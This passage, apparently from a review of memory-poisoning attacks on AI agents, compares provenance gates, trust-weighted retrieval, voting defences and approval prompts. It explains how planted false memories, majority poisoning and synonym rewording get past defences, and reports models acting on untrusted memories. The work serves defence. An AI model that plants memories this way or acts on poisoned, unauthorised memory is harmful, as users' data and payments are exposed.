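| Legitimate actions allowed, unclear source | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Default-deny fixes the problem with summaries, but it also blocks every legitimate action whose source is unclear. It doesn't help when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text, because the text did come from that tool.

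The comparison favours TMA-NM, however. The benchmark labels the repeated text as external for TMA-NM, but gives the lineage baseline only a link to a trusted tool. In practice, TMA-NM would miss hostile text that was already in an approved tool's data, such as a customer's support ticket. The benchmark also supplies the correct origin for legitimate actions with an unclear source, which is why TMA-NM allows them.

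Some of Louck's other lineage figures don't apply to MemLineage. In his Trojan Hippo test, the lineage baseline gave no protection, and attacks succeeded in 78% of runs. That baseline let an untrusted memory trigger an action unless its value conflicted with a trusted registry, and no registry entry conflicted with the attacker's address. MemLineage's gate would block the transfer of data if the software had labelled the email as external. Louck also writes that MemLineage never lets legitimate outside information lead to an action, but its gate can refer the decision to the user.

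Louck's strongest point is that MemLineage defaults to trust when evidence is missing. Ouyang and Hou describe this choice openly and offer a switch to reverse it. Louck accepts that lineage would resist the trusted-tool attack if each value carried an unforgeable record of its origin, but he would count such a system as a version of TMA-NM. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a system that records both lineage and origin. Running MemLineage's own code in the Coarse setting on Louck's scenarios would settle more of the disagreement than either set of published results does.

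### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fair test of a security system includes attackers who know how it works and look for its weakest point. Louck included an attacker who knew TMA-NM's design and added phrases such as "Bank-confirmed" to the hostile text. None of these attacks succeeded, but TMA-NM ignores such phrases, so an attacker who understood the design would have had little reason to use them. Even against undefended agents, text with these phrases succeeded only half as often as openly hostile text. Xu and colleagues also tried fake confirmations, and none succeeded because the defence they tested ignores them too.

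A better target would be the step in which the gate traces an action to the memory that led to it. In Louck's largest study, which had 4,032 runs and no successful attacks, the software did this by comparing text. He acknowledges that an attacker could evade the comparison by disguising the value, and none of the reported attacks focuses on this. *AGATE* (2026), which presents another provenance-based gate, offers some evidence that the weakness is real. Its analysis of its own failures identifies rewritten parameters and legitimate reuse of content as problems for checks that match content.

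Trojan Hippo improves its attack emails by automatically searching for versions that work against each combination of memory and defence. Jiang and colleagues haven't reported a similar search against PerMIT's verifiers, and they call this an open question. Such a search could look for text that both gets through the reader and passes the verifier, which the existing attacks were not designed to do. Ouyang and Hou's three attacks do target MemLineage's weak points, but they are scripted. A full test with attacks that a language model generates and refines remains future work.

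*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that CaMeL, FIDES and similar controls nearly eliminated attacks on benchmarks such as AgentDojo. But it adds, drawing on earlier research, that such defences have repeatedly proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks their designers hadn't anticipated.

The main results for all four memory systems come from their designers. Of these, Louck's lineage trials come closest to an outside test, but they used his own version of the rival system. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) examines provenance-gated memory on six language models, with a focus on the drawbacks of using it. An outside team could learn more about security by running the released MemLineage or TMA-NM code on an agent whose labels come from real email, web and tool connections, since the published trials mostly took the labels as given.

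## Experiments on false statements in memory

An action gate checks tool calls, so it can't catch a poisoned memory that only leads the agent to give a wrong answer. Suppose the agent reads on a stranger's web page that the company keeps backups for 30 days and saves this as a fact, but the real period is 90 days. Weeks later the user asks how long backups are kept, and the agent answers "30 days" without calling any consequential tool. The user may then act on the answer themselves, and no gate checks what they do. If they type the false number into a request to change a setting, the gate will treat it as the user's own value.

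In Louck's tests, false memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence, including his own gate, TMA-NM. His design lets an untrusted memory appear in an answer with its source and leaves the user to decide whether to believe it.

### What 360 false memories did

*Utility Under Attack*, by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, measures how much damage plain false statements can do. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs and helps build Aegis, the memory software he tested.

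He used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The evidence for each question is in about 50 chat sessions, which Aegis stores as roughly 250 memories, one per exchange. For each question, Aegis retrieves the 15 highest-ranked memories. A language model then answers from those memories alone, or responds that they don't contain the answer. With a clean memory, accuracy on 120 questions was 0.850.

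For each question, Karunanidhi gave a model the true answer and had it write three short exchanges that asserted a false one. In one case the user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the assistant in the false exchanges said there were 15. The exchanges contained no instructions, hidden text or trigger phrases. The 360 false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the memory store and reduced the number of correct answers from 102 to 36, an accuracy of 0.300.

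A false memory ranked first for every question. False memories filled three of the 15 retrieved places (20%), so Aegis was retrieving all three each time. It usually retrieved the true evidence as well. In a closely related test with the same poison, Aegis retrieved genuine evidence for 119 of the 120 questions, but the model answered only 38 correctly. The main difficulty was therefore that the model often chose the false version when it had both.

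Karunanidhi regards the result as a minimum because his attacker writes each false memory once and never refines it. But the model that wrote the false memories had the exact question and reused its key words. Someone planting text on a web page would have to guess what users will ask, so they might do less damage.

### Why content screening missed them

Aegis screens every memory before storing it. It checks the format, looks for secrets such as passwords, applies rules for injected commands, and can use a language model to judge the memory. The screen refused none of the 360 false memories.

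With all four stages running, the screen detected 83% of the attacks in a standard set of indirect prompt injections. It also flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contain suspicious words, far below the 42.8% for two widely used detectors. Karunanidhi's summary gives a false alarm rate of 1.5%, but that is the rate for the version without the language model. Unexpectedly, the secrets detector alone caught 62% of the indirect attacks, because they contained strings that looked like login details. The rules for injected commands added nothing on that set.

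A false number of playlists has no such features, so a screener could object only if it knew how many playlists the user has. Karunanidhi concludes that the problem lies with content screening in general, not just with his version of it. He tested only one system, but the argument doesn't depend on the software. During loading of the full 500-question benchmark, the same screen refused 109 genuine exchanges that seemed to contain passwords, although it rejected none of the false memories.

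An entry's content can still show signs of poisoning other than falsity. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) relies on the fact that a poisoned entry must resemble a question to be retrieved. Its detector compares each new entry's embedding with those of past questions and rejects the entry if the match is unusually close. Gowda proves that an attacker who makes small, continuous changes to the embedding to look less suspicious also makes the entry rank lower in retrieval. In experiments with three published kinds of attack, combinations of detectors caught every poisoned entry and raised no false alarms.

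But attackers edit words, not embeddings, and Gowda found that replacing words with synonyms evaded detection and barely reduced retrieval. Karunanidhi's false memories were phrased like the questions, so this detector might have caught some of them. It would have flagged them for being close to the questions, though, and a true, well-worded note can also be close to them.

Another approach judges whether a claim can be checked rather than whether it is true. The retrieval screen in *When Agents Remember Too Much* uses a language model to drop any memory that comes from an untrusted outside source and contains unverifiable claims. This would remove the false backup period, but also the correct one if the agent had learned it from a similar page.

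### Ranking memories by their source

Instead of dropping untrusted memories, Aegis ranks them lower. Leaving out three smaller terms, it scores each memory like this:

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

Similarity measures how close the memory is to the question. Trust depends only on the channel, and is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for ordinary conversation with the user. The weights w_s and w_t determine how much each counts. Because the two are added, a memory can make up for low trust with high similarity. An untrusted memory outranks one from the user's conversations if its lead in similarity is greater than:

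w_t × 0.7 / w_s

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so trust could offset a similarity lead of up to 0.175. The poison's lead over the genuine evidence was 0.32, so it usually won. Accuracy was 0.317 with these weights and 0.300 when the software ignored trust. The difference is two questions out of 120, which could easily be due to chance. Karunanidhi admits that he chose the weight by intuition and could have found the problem with a few lines of arithmetic.

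He then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 0.475. In this test, however, all the false memories and no others were labeled untrusted, so the label identified them exactly. He built two more versions of the memory to see what would happen without that exact match.

| Contents of the memory | Accuracy, trust ignored | Accuracy, larger trust weight |
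|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories are untrusted | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False memories and many harmless ones are untrusted | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| The true evidence is untrusted, and there is no poison | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

In the second version, about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless, and the larger weight still helped. But none of those harmless memories contained evidence for an answer, so ranking them lower removed distractions as well as poison. Karunanidhi warns that 0.7000 is therefore a best case.

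In the third version, the distrusted source was right. Correct answers fell from 103 to 5 because none of the true evidence was among the 15 memories retrieved for any question. The failure was at least visible, since the model said it didn't know in 96% of its answers. Real systems will seldom have all their evidence in untrusted channels, and Karunanidhi expects a proportional loss, so that an agent with 10% of its evidence from the web or from tools would lose about 10% of its answers.

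He argues that the larger weight works by excluding untrusted memories altogether. It lowers their scores by 0.245 points, while similarity can add at most 0.45, so an untrusted memory can't outrank a conversation memory with a similarity of about 0.5. That is correct when two memories compete directly, but with 15 places available, an untrusted memory only has to outrank the memory in fifteenth place. In the first version, the poison still filled 8.8% of the places. All the harmless untrusted memories were excluded in the second version, and all the true evidence in the third, so exclusion depends on what else is in the store. His conclusion that no weight would work goes beyond his measurements, which covered only two settings.

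Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of places that untrusted memories can fill, but hasn't built or tested this. His own attack suggests that the limit would have to be very low. The attack succeeded with false memories in only three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have admitted them all. A limit of one would still admit one false statement, and if the true evidence were also untrusted, only one of the two could be included.

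Karunanidhi has an interest in Aegis, but most of these results count against it, which makes them easier to believe. They still come from one memory system, one embedding model and one question-answering model.

### Answering five times and voting

Sharma's SMSR takes a different approach, limiting how often one false memory can influence an answer. Its sampling-and-voting component, which deals with false entries that carry valid tags, works as follows:

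1. Retrieve the 20 entries most relevant to the question.
2. Pick five of them at random and have the model answer from those five.
3. Repeat this until there are five answers, drawing a new random sample each time.
4. Have a judge, which is another language model, label each answer correct, malicious or neither.
5. Return an answer with the most common label.

Suppose one of the 20 entries is poisoned. A sample contains five of the 20, so it includes the poisoned entry with probability 5/20, or 0.25, and is clean with probability 0.75. In the worst case, every contaminated sample produces a malicious answer. The attacker then wins the majority if at least three of the five samples are contaminated:

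10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The attack should therefore succeed at most 10.4% of the time, however persuasive the false entry is. Ranking the false entry first doesn't help the attacker either, because all 20 entries are equally likely to enter a sample. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0% in 450 trials. When the agent wrote the false entry itself, the complete system cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

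The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned entries grows. Sharma measured this in a smaller store with ten genuine memories. Sharma also calculated the bounds for 20 retrieved entries, but tested them with no more than one poisoned entry.

| Poisoned entries | Bound, 20 retrieved | Bound, small store | Measured, small store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
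| 3 | 68.4% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

With three poisoned entries in the small store, the defence achieved almost nothing. Karunanidhi planted the same number of false memories for each question. To keep the bound at 10% against three entries, the software would have to retrieve 57 relevant ones, and many agents won't have 57 memories about the same subject. Sharma suggests limiting how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, which would make it harder to plant several entries.

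The bound also depends on how ties are broken. The proof assumes that the attacker needs three votes out of five, but the published procedure picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers could tie with two correct ones if the fifth was neither. If ties went to the attacker, the worst case for one poisoned entry would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%. An operator can avoid this by never returning a malicious answer after a tie.

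Random sampling filters out a true statement that appears in only one memory as often as it filters out a false one. Either would be in a sample only a quarter of the time and would rarely win a majority. Sharma's agent still answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, down from 90%, which suggests that few of them depended on a single memory. A question such as how many playlists somebody has might well depend on one.

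### Could a judge recognise the false answer?

Sharma needed a judge because counting identical answers failed badly. A false policy tends to produce the same statement each time, such as a spending limit of $50,000, while models with no information about the limit word their answers in many different ways. Two identical false answers can then beat three differently worded answers that the limit is unknown. On the same answers to one set of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the software counted matching text and 13.3% of the time when it counted the judge's labels.

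Each test scenario had a correct answer and a malicious one, both fixed in advance, but a deployed agent has no such answers to check against. If a company had a reliable record of its spending limit, the agent could read the limit there instead of voting on its memories.

Without a record of this kind, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that language models are poor at grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person solved much of the problem. A weak judge with good reference answers agreed with human graders more closely than a strong judge with answers written by a model. For a company's private policies, someone would have to write and maintain those reference answers.

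Sharma reports that two Claude models agreed on 97.6% of 84 labels. This shows that the labels were consistent, but two models can make the same mistake, and he collected no labels from people.

A more realistic judge would only decide which answers mean the same thing. Without knowing the real limit, it could group "the limit is $50,000" with "you may spend up to $50,000", and put all the "I don't know" answers in another group. The sampling argument would still apply to any false answer that needed a majority. But Sharma didn't test such a judge, and when most samples lacked the relevant memory, the winning answer would be that the agent doesn't know, which would defeat the attack but leave the user without an answer.

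### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses agreement, but applies it to the reasoning that each memory leads to. The software retrieves several related memories, four by default, and has the model reason about the question from each one separately. If one line of reasoning differs too much from the others, the software discards the memory that led to it and stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it is similar to one of them.

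Wei and colleagues tested this defence on MINJA, the query-only attack. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut the attack's success rate on general knowledge questions from 66.7% to 25.6%. In tests of direct poisoning of a health-records agent, every attack succeeded without a defence, and 6% to 36% succeeded with it, depending on the model and the retrieval method. The paper's headline reduction of over 95% is consistent with the retrieval stage of that test, not the final result.

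Comparing more memories made the attack less successful. In one configuration, its final success rate was 42% with two memories and 4% with eight. But more memories can also reduce an agent's accuracy. On questions that combine several conversations, Karunanidhi found that accuracy fell from 74% with 15 retrieved memories to 61% with 50, even with no poisoned memories in the store.

Sharma compared SMSR with a defence that he calls A-MemGuard-style. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of trials against that defence and 8.0% against SMSR, with 450 trials for each. The margins of error overlap slightly, and he treats the two as comparable. But unlike the original A-MemGuard, his version generates one answer with memory and one without, and falls back on the model's own knowledge if they disagree. The test questions concerned a fictional company, so the model couldn't have known its policies. True memories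 would have caused the same disagreement as false ones, and the software would have discarded them too. The 3.8% is therefore weak evidence about the original A-MemGuard, and Sharma doesn't report how many ordinary questions his version answered correctly.

A-MemGuard relies on most memories being genuine. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted many false records of the agent's own past work, which stated that required safety checks were already complete. Once these records became the majority, A-MemGuard had no basis for rejecting them. The attack succeeded in every trial on a health-records agent, with or without the defence. It was less successful on two agents that had other evidence available when making decisions. The success rate was 52% without A-MemGuard and 46% with it on one agent, and 48% without it and 38% with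 it on the other.

In these experiments, the attacker wrote directly to memory and labelled the records as the agent's own. A signature check would have rejected those records if the attacker couldn't access the signing key. Integrity checks can therefore support a vote among records by stopping attackers without the key from adding votes.

A vote also fails when there is nothing to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the comparison when only one record is available. The majority can also be out of date. If a supplier changes its bank and ten old notes give the previous account, the one correct note is in the minority.

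### Independent sources

If agreement among memories isn't enough to establish a fact, the agent has to check it against something outside the memory. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will give the same wrong answer at most 1% of the time. If one copies the other, they will give the same wrong answer 10% of the time, and even a hundred copies wouldn't reduce that.

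Agents don't seem to distinguish well between independent and manufactured corroboration. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studied agents that take part in online communities and found that signs of consensus were especially effective at influencing them. Manufactured corroboration exploits this tendency. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for coordination in the metadata of memory entries instead of in their wording. This could expose a group of entries from one attacker, but the absence of suspicious metadata doesn't prove that the sources are independent.

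Louck's rule of two independent trusted parties is a better standard, but he applies it only to the values behind consequential actions. Applying it to every answer would require two independent authorities on every subject users ask about. Even then, both authorities could be honest but wrong, for example if neither had recorded a recent change.

An agent can test some memories by using them. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, attaches the results of checks on past tasks to an agent's stored experience and uses them to decide what to retrieve, merge or retire. It outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, covering programming, terminal and web tasks. These tests measured usefulness, not security. The approach suits a memory about how to repair a program, because the agent can run the program and see whether the repair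 works. The agent can't test a stored spending limit this way, because it may see nothing go wrong when it applies the wrong limit.

Many facts in a personal assistant's memory have only one authoritative source. Only the user can confirm that they prefer morning meetings, so the agent would have to ask them. To check a stored playlist count, the agent could count the playlists in the user's Spotify account, but then it wouldn't need the stored count.

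## What provenance checks cost in use

An agent might save new bank details that a supplier has emailed. An action gate that treats outside text as untrusted then stops the agent from paying into that account on its own, even if the email is genuine. The agent has to ask the user, find another source or leave the invoice unpaid. The gate itself takes almost no computing time. Louck measured 1.3 microseconds per decision, compared with about two seconds for a language model used to judge content. Its main drawbacks are interruptions, lost information and unfinished work.

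### One workload, three levels of protection

*Ask, Forget, Repair*, by the independent researcher Radhika Motwani, measures these drawbacks on six models. Each run simulates 60 sessions of a back-office assistant that deals with 20 invented companies. The user states 20 details directly, such as a company's payout account, and another 15 legitimate details appear only in outside documents. An attacker plants 30 items in documents the assistant reads. Each model completes five runs, for a total of 150 planted items.

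A third of the planted items are standing instructions to copy material to an outside address. Another third contradict something the user said, and the rest supply a detail the user never gave. Between 1 and 40 sessions later, the user makes a request that depends on the same topic.

Motwani ran the workload under three conditions:

- **No defence.** The memory keeps no record of sources.
- **Labels shown.** The software marks the user's statements as trusted. It marks anything the model writes after reading an outside document in the same session as untrusted. The model can see the labels but is free to ignore them.
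- **Labels enforced.** Software outside the model applies rules to the same labels. A value the user stated outranks any other, and an untrusted memory can't start an action. If a request to act would use an untrusted value, the software asks the user to confirm it. A simulated user approves every correct value and, by default, one planted value in ten.

The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

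| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

All the successful attacks under enforcement went through confirmations that the simulated user approved.

Most of the variation in the undefended results comes from what each model saved. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded ones, but varied more on plain statements that an account "is now" a certain number, with Haiku saving 5 of those 50 and Luna 37. This selectivity also excluded genuine information. Of eight legitimate payout accounts that arrived in documents, Haiku saved three and Luna none, so both sometimes lacked a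 detail they needed even with no defence in place.

### Do models heed a label?

When only memories labelled untrusted were available for a request to act, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them across 566 cases. Luna used them in 19 of 196 cases, Terra in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349. When a trusted memory was also available and the model used one of the two, all six models always chose the trusted one.

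*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that labels can work. It uses 350 pairs of histories that contain the same claim, which comes from the user in one history and from a source that can't authorise the later action in the other. When the stored memory didn't mention its source, seven models took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time and the authorised one 49.4% of the time, so they didn't distinguish between the two. A correct label cut unauthorised actions to 5.8% and raised authorised ones to 53.9%. Also naming the source in the memory's text cut unauthorised actions to 2.7%, but naming it there without a label left them at 40.5%.

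Six of the seven models took the unauthorised action less than 2% of the time when they had labels. GPT-5.4 mini took it 33.1% of the time with the label alone and 13.4% of the time when the source was named too.

In one test in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), an agent decides who may access a system, and its memory overstates an employee's clearance. Tagging the memory "unverified" cut wrongly granted requests from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. An explicit instruction to distrust the memory stopped all wrong grants on all five models, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

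Giving the agent a second source worked better. With an accurate staff directory to check, the three models Kwon tested made every decision correctly and referred none. The directory was always right in this test, so the result doesn't cover a directory that is out of date or has also been poisoned.

The two studies used different models and labels. "Unverified" expresses doubt, while Zhan and colleagues' labels specify what a memory may authorise, which gives a model clearer direction. Xu and colleagues also found that readable source notes did not protect a small open-weight model.

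Many current models therefore heed a clear label, but this varies by model. GPT-6.1 Terra obeyed labels far less often than GPT-6 Luna, from the same company. Motwani points out that an operator can't know in advance which kind of model they have, and that an update can change its behaviour. An operator who needs a guarantee has to enforce the labels outside the model, as Maloyan and Namiot also argue. For Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, enforcement reduced successful attacks by at most about one percentage point, but it made these models more useful than labels alone did.

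### The price with no attacker

Motwani repeated the runs without the planted items, which left 105 requests in each run. The first three columns of figures show the share of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user. The last three show what happened to the remaining requests under enforcement.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | User confirmed | Model asked anyway | Detail missing |
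|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

Enforcement lowered scores by 3 to 14 points, leaving every model at 86%. That figure follows from the workload's design. Each of the 15 outside details required one exchange with the user, the first time a request to act depended on it, and 15 out of 105 is 14%. The software then stored the answer as the user's own statement and didn't need to ask again. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside details an agent relies on, not with the number of requests.

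Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku detected that a detail was untrusted and prompted the user to supply it. Llama tried to use the detail, so the software prompted the user to confirm it. Confirming may be less work for the user because the prompt shows the value and its source.

Showing labels without enforcing them led the more cautious models to ask the same questions repeatedly. Every five sessions, the software merged entries on the same topic and gave the merged entry the lowest trust level and earliest expiry date of its parts. If the user gives a supplier's account number and an email from the supplier also mentions an account, the merged entry is untrusted, and the agent asks the user for the number again. Details the user had already supplied were the subject of 80 of 155 exchanges with Gemini and 55 of 130 with Sonnet.

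These models did better under the enforced condition because it never merges trusted entries with untrusted ones. That rule concerns storage, so an operator could presumably adopt it without a gate.

In both conditions with labels, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted note can stay in memory, but it also deletes genuine facts that the agent needs later. Without a defence, Sonnet, Gemini and Llama never lacked a needed detail, but under enforcement they lacked one for 1% to 4% of requests. Confirmation can prevent a fact from expiring by making it count as the user's own. Llama, which prompted the most confirmations, lacked a detail for 4% of requests under enforcement, compared with 7% when the labels were only shown.

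These figures depend on a workload in which the simulated user always knows the right answer, every outside fact is eventually needed, and no fact changes. In practice, a supplier might change banks after the user has confirmed its old account. The enforced rules would rank the old account above the new one, because they can't distinguish a genuine email about the change from an attack that contradicts the user. The agent would presumably keep paying the old account until the user corrected it. On the other hand, the labels apply to whole sessions and so mark some harmless notes as untrusted. More precise lineage might reduce the overhead.

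Motwani used fixed, simple attack templates and didn't adapt them to any model or defence, so the success rates for the undefended agents and for labels alone are lower bounds.

### Why Louck reported no lost utility

Louck reports 100% legitimate utility for TMA-NM, but this figure excludes actions based only on an untrusted source, which his gate refers to the user. Motwani's 15 outside details are of this kind. If requests the user confirmed count as completed, Llama's score under enforcement rises from 86% to 96%, and Terra's from 86% to 92%. Louck and Motwani therefore agree that such actions should go to the user, but differ on whether to count the interruption as a loss.

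TMA-NM could interrupt users more often than Motwani's version. In Louck's test, no legitimate action ran without the user when only one trusted party, instead of the required two, could vouch for an outside value. TMA-NM's authorisations are also single-use, so an agent that paid the same uncorroborated supplier every month would need a new approval each time.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose a measure that makes this accounting explicit:

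TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k human approvals each) / (all tasks)

Earlier studies reported protected agents' task completion rate with no approvals allowed (TCR@0), but compared it with an undefended agent's score with no limit on approvals. In Motwani's test, Llama under enforcement completes 86% of tasks with no approvals and about 96% when one is allowed (TCR@1).

The comparison also depends on what the operator would do without the gate. A gate adds interruptions if the agent would otherwise never ask for approval. Many products already ask before every consequential action, and for their operators a gate reduces interruptions. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent of this kind running OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding basic tracking of untrusted data reduced this to about 32 without reducing the number of tasks completed, and FIDES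 needed about 19.

Provenance checks reduce task completion more when nobody is available to approve requests. *Flowsh* (2026) presents an agent command shell that tracks untrusted and private data. In its experiments, denying every approval request reduced task completion from 88.2% to 58.8% on knowledge tasks and from 67.8% to 61.8% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues reduce approvals by letting the user endorse a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task, the endorsement covers it too.

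### Filters that cannot ask

The drawbacks of provenance checks are much greater when the software deletes or blocks suspect memories and offers no way to restore them. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies agents that keep a record of what they are allowed to do. The models made mistakes when updating these records even without an attacker. In one example, a manager allows a buyer to purchase only lunches. An accounting entry later lists the lunch supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model adds refreshments to the permission.

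One tested remedy kept a permission only if every source it cited was entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions whenever the record also cited a colleague. It also missed records that cited the right manager but misstated what the manager had allowed.

Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of sessions was less damaging. Averaged over the three fields tested, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, and legitimate ones rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.0%. The model that writes the memory needed up to three times as much input text. The benefit could also disappear quickly. In one test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

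Zhan and colleagues tested an even broader rule, which gives every memory the least permissive label of any eligible source in the whole history. Under this rule, the seven models completed only 5.1% of authorised tasks, compared with 53.9% when each memory had its own correct label. GPT-5.4 mini, which often ignored the labels, accounted for almost all of the tasks completed under the rule.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy and at most 4.5% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). However, the provenance check never blocked anything, because the conversations had no field for origin and the software treated every message as the user's. The study therefore does not show how a working provenance check affects accuracy or token use, so it does not contradict these results. It could also have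 missed an accuracy loss of one or two points.

Another of the four defences used a model to judge each retrieved memory, and it withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of these decisions and found only two justified. The withheld memory was relevant to the question in 26 cases, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those. Measuring accuracy alone can therefore miss how much information a defence removes. Similarly, ranking memories by trust did little visible harm until the true evidence came from an untrusted source.

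### Approval fatigue

A gate that asks the user for approval is only as reliable as the user's answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

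In a more informative test, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a website that reported on Anthropic's results. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this comparison to justify replacing manual approval as the default. The test did not cover memories. Users do seem to read some requests carefully, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

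Fewer prompts do not always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of these seven. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action and usually chose to have the agent ask each time. They saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

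The two groups aren't strictly comparable. The second saw only the prompts its own rules produced, and Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. Some of the excessive actions also looked helpful. Of the people who reviewed everything, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let the agent read private messages.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. Approval prompts can also be too vague to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, approving a command to run a set-up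 script also approves whatever code the script contains.

Memory prompts have some advantages over these. They can show the value and its source, and in Motwani's design they appear once for each fact. Even Llama triggered only about ten prompts per 100 requests. But the default simulated user approved one planted value in ten, which looks optimistic compared with the studies of real people. When the simulated user approved half of them, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on Llama, 4% on Terra and less than 1% on four of the other models.

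In this test, the software blocks two of the three kinds of attack without asking the user. Only the third kind, planted values for details the user never gave, can reach an approval prompt. These make up a third of the attacks, so a user who carelessly approved everything would probably let only about a third of all attacks on Llama succeed. However, a real user is least likely to know the right answer in these cases, and might look up the supplier's account number in the same email that contains the planted one.

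## Audits of memory software and recovery after poisoning

An action gate can still let an attack through if the user approves the wrong request, and many agents have no gate at all. Suppose somebody notices that the customer list went to a stranger's address and traces the email to the backup note. The operator has to find everything that came from the note, stop the agent from using it, and keep the rest of the memory. Whether the operator can do this depends largely on what the memory software recorded before anyone suspected a problem.

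### What memory products record

According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, each memory write should carry its source type, time, author, supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a confidence level and an update history. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, found that memory products differ in how much of this information they can hold. He proposed a common format for memory operations and connected it to five storage systems. The two SQL databases could store an entry's source in a dedicated column. For Mem0, Letta and Cognee, he had to put the source in general-purpose tags or metadata.

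Some gaps would hinder a clean-up. Cognee's public interface doesn't return a stable identifier for a new entry, so an application can't later delete that entry by ID. In Mem0, Letta and Cognee, an expiry request with no conditions matched every memory instead of producing an error.

A source field can also be incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a memory's citations may cover only part of the history behind it. The stranger's web page could therefore have shaped a note that doesn't cite it.

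*Always-On Agents*, a survey published in June 2026, found that only 27 of 435 works on agent memory offered any way to roll back changes. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Later studies have started to measure this.

### Revoked memories that still drive actions

An operator who finds the backup note may prefer to mark it as withdrawn, because deleting it would destroy evidence. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether such a mark has any effect. It studies *soft revocation*, in which the software marks an outdated fact as invalid but keeps it for audits and questions about the past.

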